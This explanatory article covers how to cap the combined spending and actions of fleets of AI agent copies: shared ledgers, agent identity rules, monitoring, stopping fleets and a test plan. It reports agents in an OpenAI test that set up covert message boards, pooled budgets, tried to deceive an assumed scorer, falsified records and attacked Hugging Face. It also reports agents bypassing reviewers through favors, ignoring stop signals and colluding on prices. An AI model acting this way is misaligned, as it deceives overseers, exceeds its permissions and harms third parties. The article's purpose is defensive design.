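The proposal is weaker against unregistered copies. Banks, suppliers and other participants would refuse to deal with them, but the master control can't stop someone from running an openly available model on other hardware. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the protection to grow with the share of registered agents. If only half of the suppliers check the register, an unregistered copy can buy from the other half.

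Unregistered replication is a realistic concern. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 study by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivial to break into, so the study shows that the model could install and run itself once inside, but not that it could break into well-defended computers. The master control has no test results yet, but Blycha and colleagues plan a simulation to compare it with other arrangements, such as controlling every replicant separately on equal terms.

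### Shared credentials and several providers

If all 1,000 purchasing copies log in with the same key, a supplier can easily enforce a single total but can't tell from its records which copy placed a bad order. The company can't use those records to enforce its $100 cap on each copy either, and canceling the key to stop one faulty copy also stops the other 999.

Giving each copy a separate account is a problem because the supplier may grant every account its own credit limit. The company should instead give each copy its own credential and tie all the credentials to one account. The supplier can then add up all the copies' orders, and the company can identify and disconnect a single copy.

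Redpanda's reports can group spending by an agent's name or by a permanent ID. If someone deletes an agent and reuses its name for an unrelated one, a report grouped by name combines the spending of both. Redpanda therefore recommends grouping by ID when reviewing past spending.

Many tools can't identify their callers. *AIP* reports a scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. None had authentication. If the company's copies use a server without authentication, the company's gateway has to record which copy made each request.

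A fleet that uses several model providers has the same problem as the one with two data centers. If the company wants to limit spending on model calls to $500 but sets that limit with each of two providers, its copies can spend $1,000. It could instead set limits of $300 with one provider and $200 with the other, or send all the calls through its own gateway and keep one balance. The number of providers doesn't affect the limit on purchases as long as every order goes through the company's gateway.

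### Rules on agent identity

A company can't identify other people's agents alone, but public rules could help. Several governments have started working on this, but Blycha and colleagues found no national digital identity system in force that covers AI agents in their survey. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems in a public database. Each entry identifies a system and its provider but doesn't track what the system does, and most agents probably fall outside the requirement.

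In June 2026, Australia added a section on agents to its technical standard for government AI. It calls for each agent to have a unique identity and access only to the information and tools it needs. These measures would help an agency trace an action, but the standard treats agents one at a time. A draft law sent to Vietnam's National Assembly in October would give software an electronic identity that can be linked to its owner. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents, and the US standards agency, NIST, has begun work on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do.

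A draft standard called Transaction Tokens for Agents would pass the identities of the user and the agent along a chain of calls. Zhu and Wang point out that it doesn't include a running balance or a way to give one agent the exclusive right to spend part of a budget.

A ledger keeper could use these measures to identify whose agent is acting, but they don't set a combined limit or make anyone responsible for enforcing one. If all 150 irrigation copies were registered, the water authority would know which farmer to contact about each pump. To protect the aquifer, it would also need a shared count of the water pumped that day and the power to refuse the 101st unit.

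## Planning for copies that communicate and cooperate

The company can count its copies by registering each one, but registration doesn't show whether they act separately. Its $100 cap restricts what one purchasing agent can do alone, but several copies that exchange messages can together do what none could do under its own limit.

### What copies can do together

Suppose a fraudulent supplier wants to sell the company a useless machine for $750. No single copy can pay that much, but eight copies can if the supplier sends eight invoices of $93.75. Pooling budgets raises the most that capped copies can spend on one thing from $100 to $100 times the number of copies that cooperate. The most that 1,000 copies can spend in total is still $100,000 a day.

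Pooling also makes large losses more likely. A fraudster can take at most $100 from each isolated copy, so taking $10,000 means deceiving 100 of them. If the first copy recommends the fraudster as a supplier to 99 others and they believe it, the fraudster only has to deceive one. To catch both problems, the gateway can add up payments to each supplier across all copies and flag a new supplier for staff to review when its total for the day passes, say, $300.

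Copies can also divide a job that none of them is allowed to do alone. If the company lets a copy either place a large order or approve one, but never both, two copies can approve each other's orders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group of agents may have dangerous capabilities that no single member has. One of its examples is GTG-1002, an incident in which attackers split harmful tasks among several agents and Anthropic's monitoring systems failed to catch them.

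Copies can share what they learn. Suppose staff confirm urgent orders with a four-digit code, and each copy gets three guesses. A single copy has a 0.03% chance of guessing the code. If all 1,000 copies guess separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. If they divide the 10,000 possible codes among themselves, the chance rises only to 30%, but the copy that finds the code can pass it to the other 999. If the gateway instead allowed ten wrong guesses for the whole fleet, the chance of success would be 0.1%.

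### Teamwork, similar choices and unplanned contact

Copies can act together because their owner planned it, because they think alike, or because they have found an unintended way to communicate. The owner needs a different response to each of these causes.

| Why the copies act together | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planned teamwork | A lead copy splits a large order among ten helpers | One budget for the whole team |
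| Similar choices without contact | Every copy accepts the same forged invoice | A fleet limit that allows for common faults |
| Unplanned communication | Copies leave notes for one another in the comments on their orders | Close or monitor the channel, and don't rely on limits that assume separate copies |

Cutting off communication between copies does not stop them from making similar choices, and the line between similar choices and communication is not always clear. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of experiments at Anthropic, describes agents that colluded on prices through public signals without communicating directly.

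The company needs a record of what each copy read, as well as what it wrote, to tell afterwards whether copies acted alike because they communicated or because they share a fault. If two copies place matching orders and one had read the other's note, communication is the likely explanation. If neither had read anything from the other, a shared fault is more likely.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

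In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in an internal service they all used. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

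The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report.

Both accounts trace the trouble to impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway. They believed that an automated scorer would check the records of their work for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they set out to deceive it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

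| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first message asking others for help |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an improvised message board, but they let the test continue |
| July 4–6 | Heavy traffic from agents brings down the shared service. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
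| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds login credentials for Hugging Face and posts them to the board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face, informs the company and stops the tests |

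OpenAI had a warning on June 27 but did not detect the later activity until July 19, which was 11 days after the new board appeared and six days after the attack ended. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or its significance when the tests resumed.

### How the agents pooled their budgets

Each agent had its own budget for its task. A budget normally limits how far an agent can take a project, but here the projects outlasted the agents that began them. The agent that started the main board later received a message from a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent the new one a file of its findings, and the new one took over.

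That newcomer became the most important coordinator before the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that while it was active, it sent about 10% of assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about a sixth to a half.

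The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Some of the agents that volunteered crashed or ended their own runs. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but others pressed it to go ahead. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

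These experiments help explain how the group got further than its members could have alone. If an experiment ends an agent's run, that agent can't use the result, but the rest of the group can. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached by itself. This is an informed judgment, since nobody ran an agent alone for comparison. If the judgment is right, an owner who tests one copy with a large budget could still underestimate what many copies with small budgets can do.

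A copy can still do harm when its budget is nearly gone. For example, a purchasing agent with $5 left can cancel orders, email suppliers and reveal prices. The company should therefore withdraw a copy's access when its task ends or when its remaining budget is too small to be useful.

Credentials spread in a similar way. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the shared service, and agents later posted other credentials they found. Once one agent had posted the Hugging Face logins, any agent that read the board could use them. An owner whose copies can communicate should assume that each copy has every permission that any of them has.

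Participation in the attack rose quickly, from about 20% of agents to over 90% of the 533 active on the board at the time, after one agent showed that a way in had worked. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical but expected it to help the group. These agents had already joined a board devoted largely to cheating, so ordinary copies might be less willing. Still, if a bad idea could affect 90% of the purchasing fleet's spending, the company would have to set its fleet limit at about $11,000 a day to keep losses within $10,000.

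The agents also made their own rules, such as naming owners for shared files, asking one another to hold off on risky changes and allowing vetoes. These rules often worked, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. The agents' owner shouldn't count on such rules to limit harm to outsiders, because the agents made them to avoid interfering with one another.

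Smaller reasoning budgets might have reduced the problem, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer. Per-copy limits can therefore make cooperation less common, but they don't limit what a group can do once it forms.

### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read all of this themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the agents were deliberately deceiving them.

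Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record, though every case they found was a small and obvious test. They couldn't run the internal research model that produced most of the activity. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report, but they say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

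The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off some of its normal safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had trained the internal model to be very persistent. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems during the same evaluation. A fleet of purchasing agents is therefore unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use.

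The communication itself may have been a side effect of training for teamwork. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official messaging tool, and it believes that they generalized from this to improvised channels. Training copies to work together as planned may therefore also make them better at finding one another. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

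### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI stopped using the internal model and announced changes in four areas. To improve isolation, it is restricting network access, running risky agents in separate virtual machines, and isolating or replacing services that agents share. These services can connect agents that appear to be separate. Wijk and colleagues point out that the service in this case wasn't designed to stop its users from communicating.

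OpenAI is also expanding automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most severe cases it pages someone at any hour, and if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

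OpenAI also plans to train models to resist harmful messages from unverified sources, and to treat unauthorized coordination between agents as a reason to escalate an incident. These measures should make a repeat less likely, but a builder would still need a combined limit for any agents that manage to communicate.

This may not be the only such case. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were probably a different group from the agents in this case.

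### Favors that bypass a reviewer

Agents can also get around a safeguard just by being helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had separate tasks in the same codebase. One agent, the requester, needed a change to a file that belonged to the other, the helper. The software blocked the requester from making the change, and the requester's instructions were to ask a reviewer.

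In the main benchmark, each pair worked through 12 tasks, and the reviewer was available only for the first two. The helper had permission to edit its own files, but it had no instruction to help, got no reward for helping, and needed nothing from the requester in return. If it made the requested change anyway, without a review, the researchers counted this as a favor.

Helpers did at least one favor in 58.8% of 400 runs across four models, and they explicitly refused in 1.4% of tasks. In a second benchmark based on real software projects, every model did favors in 95% of its runs.

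In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's service. A safe alternative was always available, but 43.7% of the favors on these tasks harmed the absent team. Favors by Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never caused harm, while harm rates for the other three models ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the model and the warm-up tasks.

The researchers then tried several ways to reduce the harm, using a GPT model and only tasks with traps. One penalized favors that harmed the absent team. The others told the agents, after something broke, either which files had changed or exactly which change was responsible. The rate in the last column is the share of tasks with a favor multiplied by the share of favors that did harm.

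| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| List of changed files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Exact cause of the harm | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty cut the share of harmful favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, while favors overall fell only from 77.5% to 70.5%. The agents mostly learned to help more safely instead of helping less. Telling them the exact cause worked almost as well and left them more willing to help. Total harm still grows with the number of agents, as it does with Overman and Bayati's penalty, so doubling their number would roughly cancel out the improvement.

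Choudhury and colleagues also tested different rules on a mixture of tasks. Without any extra rule, helpers did favors on 86% of tasks. When agents were told to send requests only to the reviewer, requesters obeyed, but helpers could still see the requests in a shared channel and volunteered on 61% of tasks. A rule that agents edit only what their own task required stopped favors completely, but requesters then couldn't finish their tasks while the reviewer was away.

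Removing the shared channel reduced favors to 20% of tasks. Helpers no longer volunteered, but requesters could still ask them directly. A third of the remaining favors on trap tasks did harm, so reducing communication did not make favors reliably safe.

A tight budget also reduced favors, from 86% of tasks when the helper had 15 turns to 43% with eight and none with four. But when the researchers told helpers with four turns to help if they could, the rate rose to 87%. Agents with little budget left in the OpenAI incident were also willing to help when asked, although many of them believed their own tasks were already lost, whereas the helpers in this experiment still had tasks to finish. A small budget therefore does not reliably stop copies from cooperating.

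In the purchasing company, a copy might be waiting for approval to buy a $60 chair while the approvals desk is closed. Another copy with an approved furniture order could add the chair to it. Both copies would stay under $100, and each order would come from a copy with permission to buy furniture. To catch this, the gateway has to check that every item belongs to the staff request the copy is working on. This check enforces the own-task rule in software. The company also needs a backup for the approvals desk, so an absence doesn't stop all the work.

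### Why teams need to communicate

An owner could try to avoid all these problems by stopping copies from communicating, but the fleet would lose some useful abilities. If one purchasing agent discovered a forged invoice, it couldn't warn the other 999. Two copies might also order the same part because neither could check what the other was doing.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its first computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Martin, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that showed which parts of the proof were ready to work on.

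In another experiment, Anthropic had agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. 冷眸 reports that 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the forum, because the agents using it produced about four times as much text and found around half of their flaws in code that the separate agents weren't told to search. Within the same code, both groups produced about the same amount of text per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so each group found some that the other missed.

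Communication doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Anthropic found that agents work well when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and answer, but have trouble coordinating as equals with their own goals. In a test 冷眸 describes, agents had to combine information scattered among them. Even the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. Making the agents more skeptical suppressed correct objections, while keeping them open-minded made them easier to manipulate. The purchasing company would face the same tradeoff, because copies that trust one another's fraud warnings may also trust a false recommendation.

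### Isolation or a recorded channel

Instead of isolating the copies, an owner can give them an official channel and keep a record of everything they send.

| | Isolation | Recorded channel |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Copies can't recruit one another or share credentials | Copies can work as a team, and staff can see what they are planning |
| Main cost | Duplicated work and no warnings between copies | Someone has to monitor the messages |
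| How it can fail | Copies find a channel that nobody is watching | The monitor misses a harmful message, or copies communicate elsewhere |
| Best suited to | Tests of dangerous abilities, and tasks that don't depend on one another | Projects whose parts depend on one another |

Anthropic combined the two in its 1,000-agent Fermat project, where the isolated agents could communicate only through the gateway. Martin reports that an automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed every action. The setup is a useful example for other fleets, but the project was a fairly easy test of the controls because the theorem has a known proof. The agents had an achievable task, so they had less reason to look for a way around the rules than OpenAI's agents did.

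An official channel may also make copies less likely to improvise their own, but nobody seems to have tested this with a large fleet. OpenAI's agents apparently learned to improvise from training with an official tool, which gives some reason to doubt it. The company should therefore look for unofficial channels even if it provides a good official one, including in places where copies can leave text, such as order comments and file names.

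A record helps only if someone examines it in time. Investigators used the surviving messages on OpenAI's board to reconstruct much of what happened, but only after the attack. The agents sent roughly 14,000 messages and files a day. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take 117 hours a day, or about 15 people working full time. A large fleet therefore needs automated monitoring, with staff reading the messages it flags and a random sample of the rest. The monitor should preferably run on a different model, because a copy of the fleet's model could make the same mistakes.

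The gateway should attach the sender's identity to each message. On OpenAI's message board, agents could post under any name, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. If the gateway verifies the sender, copies don't have to, and staff can trace a bad recommendation to its source.

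Messages should also carry information but not authority. A purchasing agent could tell others that a supplier is cheap or that an invoice looks forged, but it couldn't transfer its budget, approve an order or hand over its credentials. The gateway would still check every purchase against the staff request, the supplier's total and the fleet limit, whatever the copies had told one another.

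## Testing a fleet limit and stopping the fleet in time

A gateway can block an order that would break the fleet limit, but it can't block harmful actions that it doesn't detect. If all 1,000 purchasing agents start telling suppliers the highest price the company would pay, someone has to notice and stop them, and they will keep sending messages until the stop takes effect.

### The harm done before the last copy stops

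Let N be the number of copies, r the number of harmful actions each one takes per minute, and T the number of minutes from the breach until every copy has stopped. The harmful actions after the breach then total

N × r × T

If 1,000 copies each send two messages a minute, the fleet sends 10,000 messages during a five-minute delay. The mail provider in the earlier example suspends the company's account at 5,000 messages a day, which this fleet would reach in two and a half minutes.

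The company can also use the formula to work out how quickly it must stop the fleet. If it can tolerate 6,000 such messages, the whole fleet has to stop within three minutes. If it can't stop the fleet that fast, it can limit the sending rate in advance. A gateway that lets through only 500 messages a minute would cut the five-minute total to 2,500.

The delay has four parts, shown here with illustrative times.

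| Part of the delay | Time | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a monitor picks up the bad messages | 2 minutes | 4,000 |
| Decision: someone decides to stop the fleet | 1.5 minutes | 3,000 |
| Delivery: the stop signal reaches the copies | 0.5 minutes | 1,000 |
| Completion: messages already on their way go out | 1 minute | 2,000 |

The formula assumes that every copy stops and that N stays the same. A single copy that misses the signal and carries on for 12 hours sends another 1,440 messages. If the copies keep starting helpers during the delay, N grows, so the gateway should block new copies as soon as an alarm goes off.

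Detection can take much longer than the time between two readings. Nagaraj and Lee give the expected delay as

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/D)

where Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerance for false alarms, and D measures how clearly one reading separates faulty behavior from normal behavior. With α at 0.001 and D at 0.2, a monitor needs about 35 readings. In their example, a faulty trading agent takes 20 seconds to reach its borrowing limit. A monitor that takes a reading every tenth of a second detects the fault in 3.5 seconds, but one that takes a reading every 30 seconds needs over 17 minutes.

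Adding monitors helps less if they all read the same log. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, going from one monitor to five cuts the variance of their combined reading by 40%, and no number of monitors can cut it by more than half.

Deciding whether to stop the fleet can be just as slow. OpenAI took 11 days to detect its agents' second message board, and the procedure it adopted afterward can still take an hour. The purchasing fleet would send 120,000 messages in that time. The company could instead have the gateway pause all messages automatically when an alarm goes off, and let staff decide whether to resume.

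### Getting a stop to every copy

Asking the copies to stop isn't enough. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested six models on a task in which a stop signal appeared partway through. The agents obeyed in only 28 of 120 runs, including all 20 with Gemini. When the surrounding software enforced the signal, all 120 runs halted without another tool action. The design guaranteed this result, so it mainly confirms that the software worked, and it doesn't apply to agents running outside that software.

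The company could also withdraw the copies' credentials. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent making 100 calls a second after an administrator had withdrawn its permission. With a credential that expired after 60 seconds, the agent made 6,000 more calls. When the system announced the withdrawal immediately, the announcement took five seconds to arrive, and the agent made 500 more calls. With a credential valid for only 50 calls, the agent could make at most 50 more, no matter how fast it worked.

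That last bound applies to each credential separately. If 1,000 copies each have a credential for 50 messages, together they can send 50,000 more. At two messages a minute per copy, this would take 25 minutes, and a one-minute expiry would limit the total to about 2,000. The company should put both limits on every credential, because the time limit stops slow copies sooner and the call limit stops fast ones. If all messages go through one gateway, closing it stops new messages at once, even from copies whose credentials are still valid.

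Stopping a fleet may require several parties to act together. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that a model provider can cut off new output while other software is still carrying out instructions the model has already issued. None of the legal instruments it surveys provides for a halt at several places at once. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer, since it lists separate measures for stopping the model, ending access, suspending a pattern of use and shutting down a system. In the OpenAI incident, the agents exchanged messages through a shared service, which would be another place to close.

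Actions already under way are the hardest to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancel and timeout functions of six toolkits for building agents. Five of them can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a refusal came too late to stop it. Some tools also finished their work after the toolkit had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

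In tasks that could provoke the fault, 215 of 1,200 runs with real models in control let an action through during a pause. In more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear unless someone planted instructions that triggered it. Khan's fix is a gate outside the toolkit that every action has to pass through. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per change.

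### Actions that no stop can undo

A long delay matters less if the company can undo what happened in the meantime. Suppose the copies place 150 orders and send 10,000 messages before they stop. If suppliers allow cancellations within an hour, the company can reverse the orders and may lose only the cancellation fees. But if the messages revealed the highest price the company would pay, it can't make suppliers forget that price. The company should therefore total reversible and irreversible actions separately, and set a much lower limit for the irreversible ones.

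Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't lower the risk of an irreversible event at all. Their model has three kinds of control: review, which catches harmful actions; reversibility, which undoes them; and prevention, which makes them impossible. Suppose an irreversible event has probability p and costs at least θ. Without prevention, the average loss in the worst share w of cases is at least

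θ × min(1, p/w)

however much review and reversibility the owner adds. In their example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.594% and w is 1%. The average loss in the worst 1% of cases is then at least $29,700, although the owner will accept only $2,500.

They also prove a version for events over time. If irreversible events happen at an average rate of Λ, the probability of at least one during a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). At a rate of one per 1,000 days, that is about 31% over a year, however many monitors the owner has. Halving the rate, perhaps by taking a dangerous permission away from half the copies, would lower that probability to about 17%.

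Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. The first assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible action. The second assumes that the action takes no time and that nothing a monitor triggers can change how often such actions happen. Nagaraj and Lee defend this by pointing out that a monitor can detect an instantaneous action only after it has happened.

They acknowledge that if review can block the action with probability q, the bound shrinks to 1 − q times its original value. In their example, review would have to block about 92% of these actions to lower the bound to $2,500. But the bound is a minimum. The average in their simulation was about $148,000, and lowering that to $2,500 would require review to block over 98% of these actions. This is demanding but not obviously impossible, so whether monitoring can substitute for prevention depends on the system.

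The assumptions also leave out early warnings. A faulty copy may behave oddly for an hour before it does anything irreversible, and a monitor that stops it during that hour lowers the risk. The second result covers only whether an irreversible event happens, not how many follow. Stopping the fleet after one minute instead of five still prevents 8,000 of the 10,000 messages.

In their model, Nagaraj and Lee count approval at a gateway as prevention if every action of a given kind has to wait for a person's confirmation. They also count settlement delays and hard limits at the gateway as prevention. If the gateway requires approval only for actions that a monitor has flagged, they count it as monitoring, because unflagged actions go straight through. Mandatory approval for payments to new suppliers is therefore prevention, although some risk remains because staff can approve a forged invoice.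 An approval function that lets other actions through during the pause, as in Khan's tests, wouldn't count as prevention.

Delaying an irreversible action can also make it reversible for a while. If the mail server holds every outgoing message for ten minutes and the fleet stops within five minutes of the first bad one, staff have at least five minutes to delete the waiting messages before any bad one goes out. Monitoring is then useful again, because it can detect a bad message while staff can still prevent the damage.

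### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault in ordinary trading software. The firm had set a limit on the account where the unwanted trades ended up, but the limit didn't stop any of them.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight sent trading orders to the market through a router that ran on eight servers. In the days before the failure, a technician copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the technician's work.

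The eighth server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened, customer orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it couldn't detect that the customer orders had been filled.

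In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account that collected these trades, but had not linked it to any automatic control. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic check could have blocked further orders within about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool recorded trades only after they happened, sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. Some trading groups had their own limits, but these didn't count outstanding orders, much like a ledger without reservations.

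The company also had an early warning. From about 8:01 that morning, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If someone had acted on them, the irreversible trades might never have happened. This is a good reason not to accept Nagaraj and Lee's assumption for every system.

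Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. After trading began, its engineers looked for the cause of the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began making the same error. They should have disconnected the router before looking for the cause.

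### Limits on the total before each trade

Knight was already subject to a rule on total limits, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The rule, 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would exceed a credit or capital limit "in the aggregate". The limits must cover each customer's total and the broker's own. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

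*Market Access Controls*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes two ways firms can meet the requirement. They can give each account or system a small limit and make sure the limits add up to a reasonable total, or they can add up usage across accounts and systems before each trade. The purchasing company has the same choice between separate shares and a pool. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that some firms still depend on several stand-alone controls without considering the total.

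The rule only covers the total at one broker. A customer with accounts at five brokers can have five separate limits, just as a fleet can have a separate budget with each model provider.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule. The SEC (2013) criticized Knight for reviewing its controls mostly by listing them and checking that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A test of a fleet limit should therefore include deliberate failures.

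### A test plan

The company can run its tests with simulated suppliers and a simulated mail server that keep their own records, because a payment missing from the ledger can't be found by checking the ledger alone. After each test, the tester should compare the ledger with those records to check that Zhu and Wang's two conservation laws still hold.

| Test | Pass condition | What a failure looks like in the logs |
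|---|---|---|
| 1. Simultaneous requests: with $100 left, 50 copies each place a $60 order at the same moment | One order reaches the supplier, and the gateway refuses 49 | Several approvals show the same starting balance |
| 2. Lost and late replies: the supplier accepts an order, but the receipt arrives a day later or never | The money stays in quarantine until there is a receipt, or proof that the order can't go through | A refund after a timeout, then a receipt for the same order |
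| 3. Partition: the link between two data centers fails while each has enough orders to spend the whole balance | Together they spend no more than the balance at the time of the failure | Each ledger looks correct, but their approvals add up to more than the balance |
| 4. Restarts: the tester kills the gateway and some copies just before and after each save | No order goes out twice, and no allowance resets | Two orders for one staff request, or a copy's total for the day drops to zero |
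| 5. Spawned copies: a copy with $100 starts helpers, which start more, until there are 40 copies | The 40 copies spend at most $100 in total, and all are in the register | A new budget with no matching deduction, or spending by an unregistered copy |
| 6. Uncounted routes: copies try to pay by card, from another department's account or directly through a supplier's website | Every attempt fails | Nothing in the gateway's log, but a payment in the bank's or supplier's records |
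| 7. Common fault: all 1,000 copies receive instructions to accept a forged invoice | Losses stay within $10,000, and the alarm goes off within the planned time | Many small approvals for one supplier, each within its copy's cap |
| 8. Stop at full load: the tester triggers an alarm while all 1,000 copies are sending messages | At most 10,000 messages go out after the breach, and none after the stop is complete | Deliveries after the software reported that the fleet had stopped |

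Running the tests in this order makes failures easier to trace. If two copies can both spend the same $60 in the first test, the results of the later tests will be hard to interpret.

In the first test, the combined requests must exceed the remaining balance, or even a faulty gateway will pass. The tester should repeat the test many times, because small differences in timing can hide the error. If 1,000 independent repeats produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A fleet that meets the same situation 1,000 times a day could still fail up to three times a day, so someone should also inspect the code to confirm that the check and the reservation are one step.

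The restart test should include copies that were waiting for approval. In LangGraph, one of the toolkits Khan tested, a step that resumed after a pause started again from the beginning, so an action before the pause happened twice. Three of the other toolkits recorded finished work and didn't repeat it.

To test for the common fault, the tester should leave a few copies on an old version of the instructions, as Knight accidentally did with its eighth server. The test should also look like ordinary work, because a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well in the test and badly in use, as Nagaraj and Lee warn.

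The stop test should record the time of five events: the first bad message, the alarm, the decision to stop, the arrival of the stop signal at the last copy, and the last delivery. The four gaps between these times make up the delay, so the company can see which one to shorten. Under Khan's definition of a working stop, the test should also check that no action goes ahead during a pause or after a person has rejected it, and that none happens twice when the fleet resumes.

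A sudden stop can also leave the ledger incomplete. Khan notes in *Token Budgets* that if software cancels a model's response partway through, the provider's final report of the charge may never arrive, so the full reservation has to stay in place.

The tester can check the tests by breaking a control on purpose. The first test should fail if the lock is removed, and the second should fail if the ledger refunds money after a timeout. Zhu and Wang planted the timeout refund and a flaw in how their software validated old certificates, and their tests caught both.

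### What a passed test leaves unproved

A pass applies only to the version of the fleet that the company tested. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a change to the instructions or tools can have effects as wide as those of a new version of the model. The simulated suppliers may also be more reliable than the real ones, which might not always report the full charge. Staff may also respond more slowly at three in the morning than in a drill on a weekday afternoon.

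The most serious gap is harm that the company's ledger doesn't measure, because it counts only dollars, orders and messages. Suppose a few copies send 50 messages in a week, each telling a supplier the highest price the company would pay. The copies would be well within every quota, and all eight tests would still pass. If those suppliers raise their prices by 2% on $5 million of purchases a year, the company loses $100,000 a year, ten times the daily loss it was willing to accept. The logs would contain only permitted messages and correctly recorded payments.

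Nobody can write a pass condition for a harm they haven't thought of, but staff can look for such harms by reading a random sample of what the copies have done. This is slow when the harm is rare. If one message in 1,000 leaks a price and staff read 100 random messages a day, they will take about ten days on average to find the first leak.
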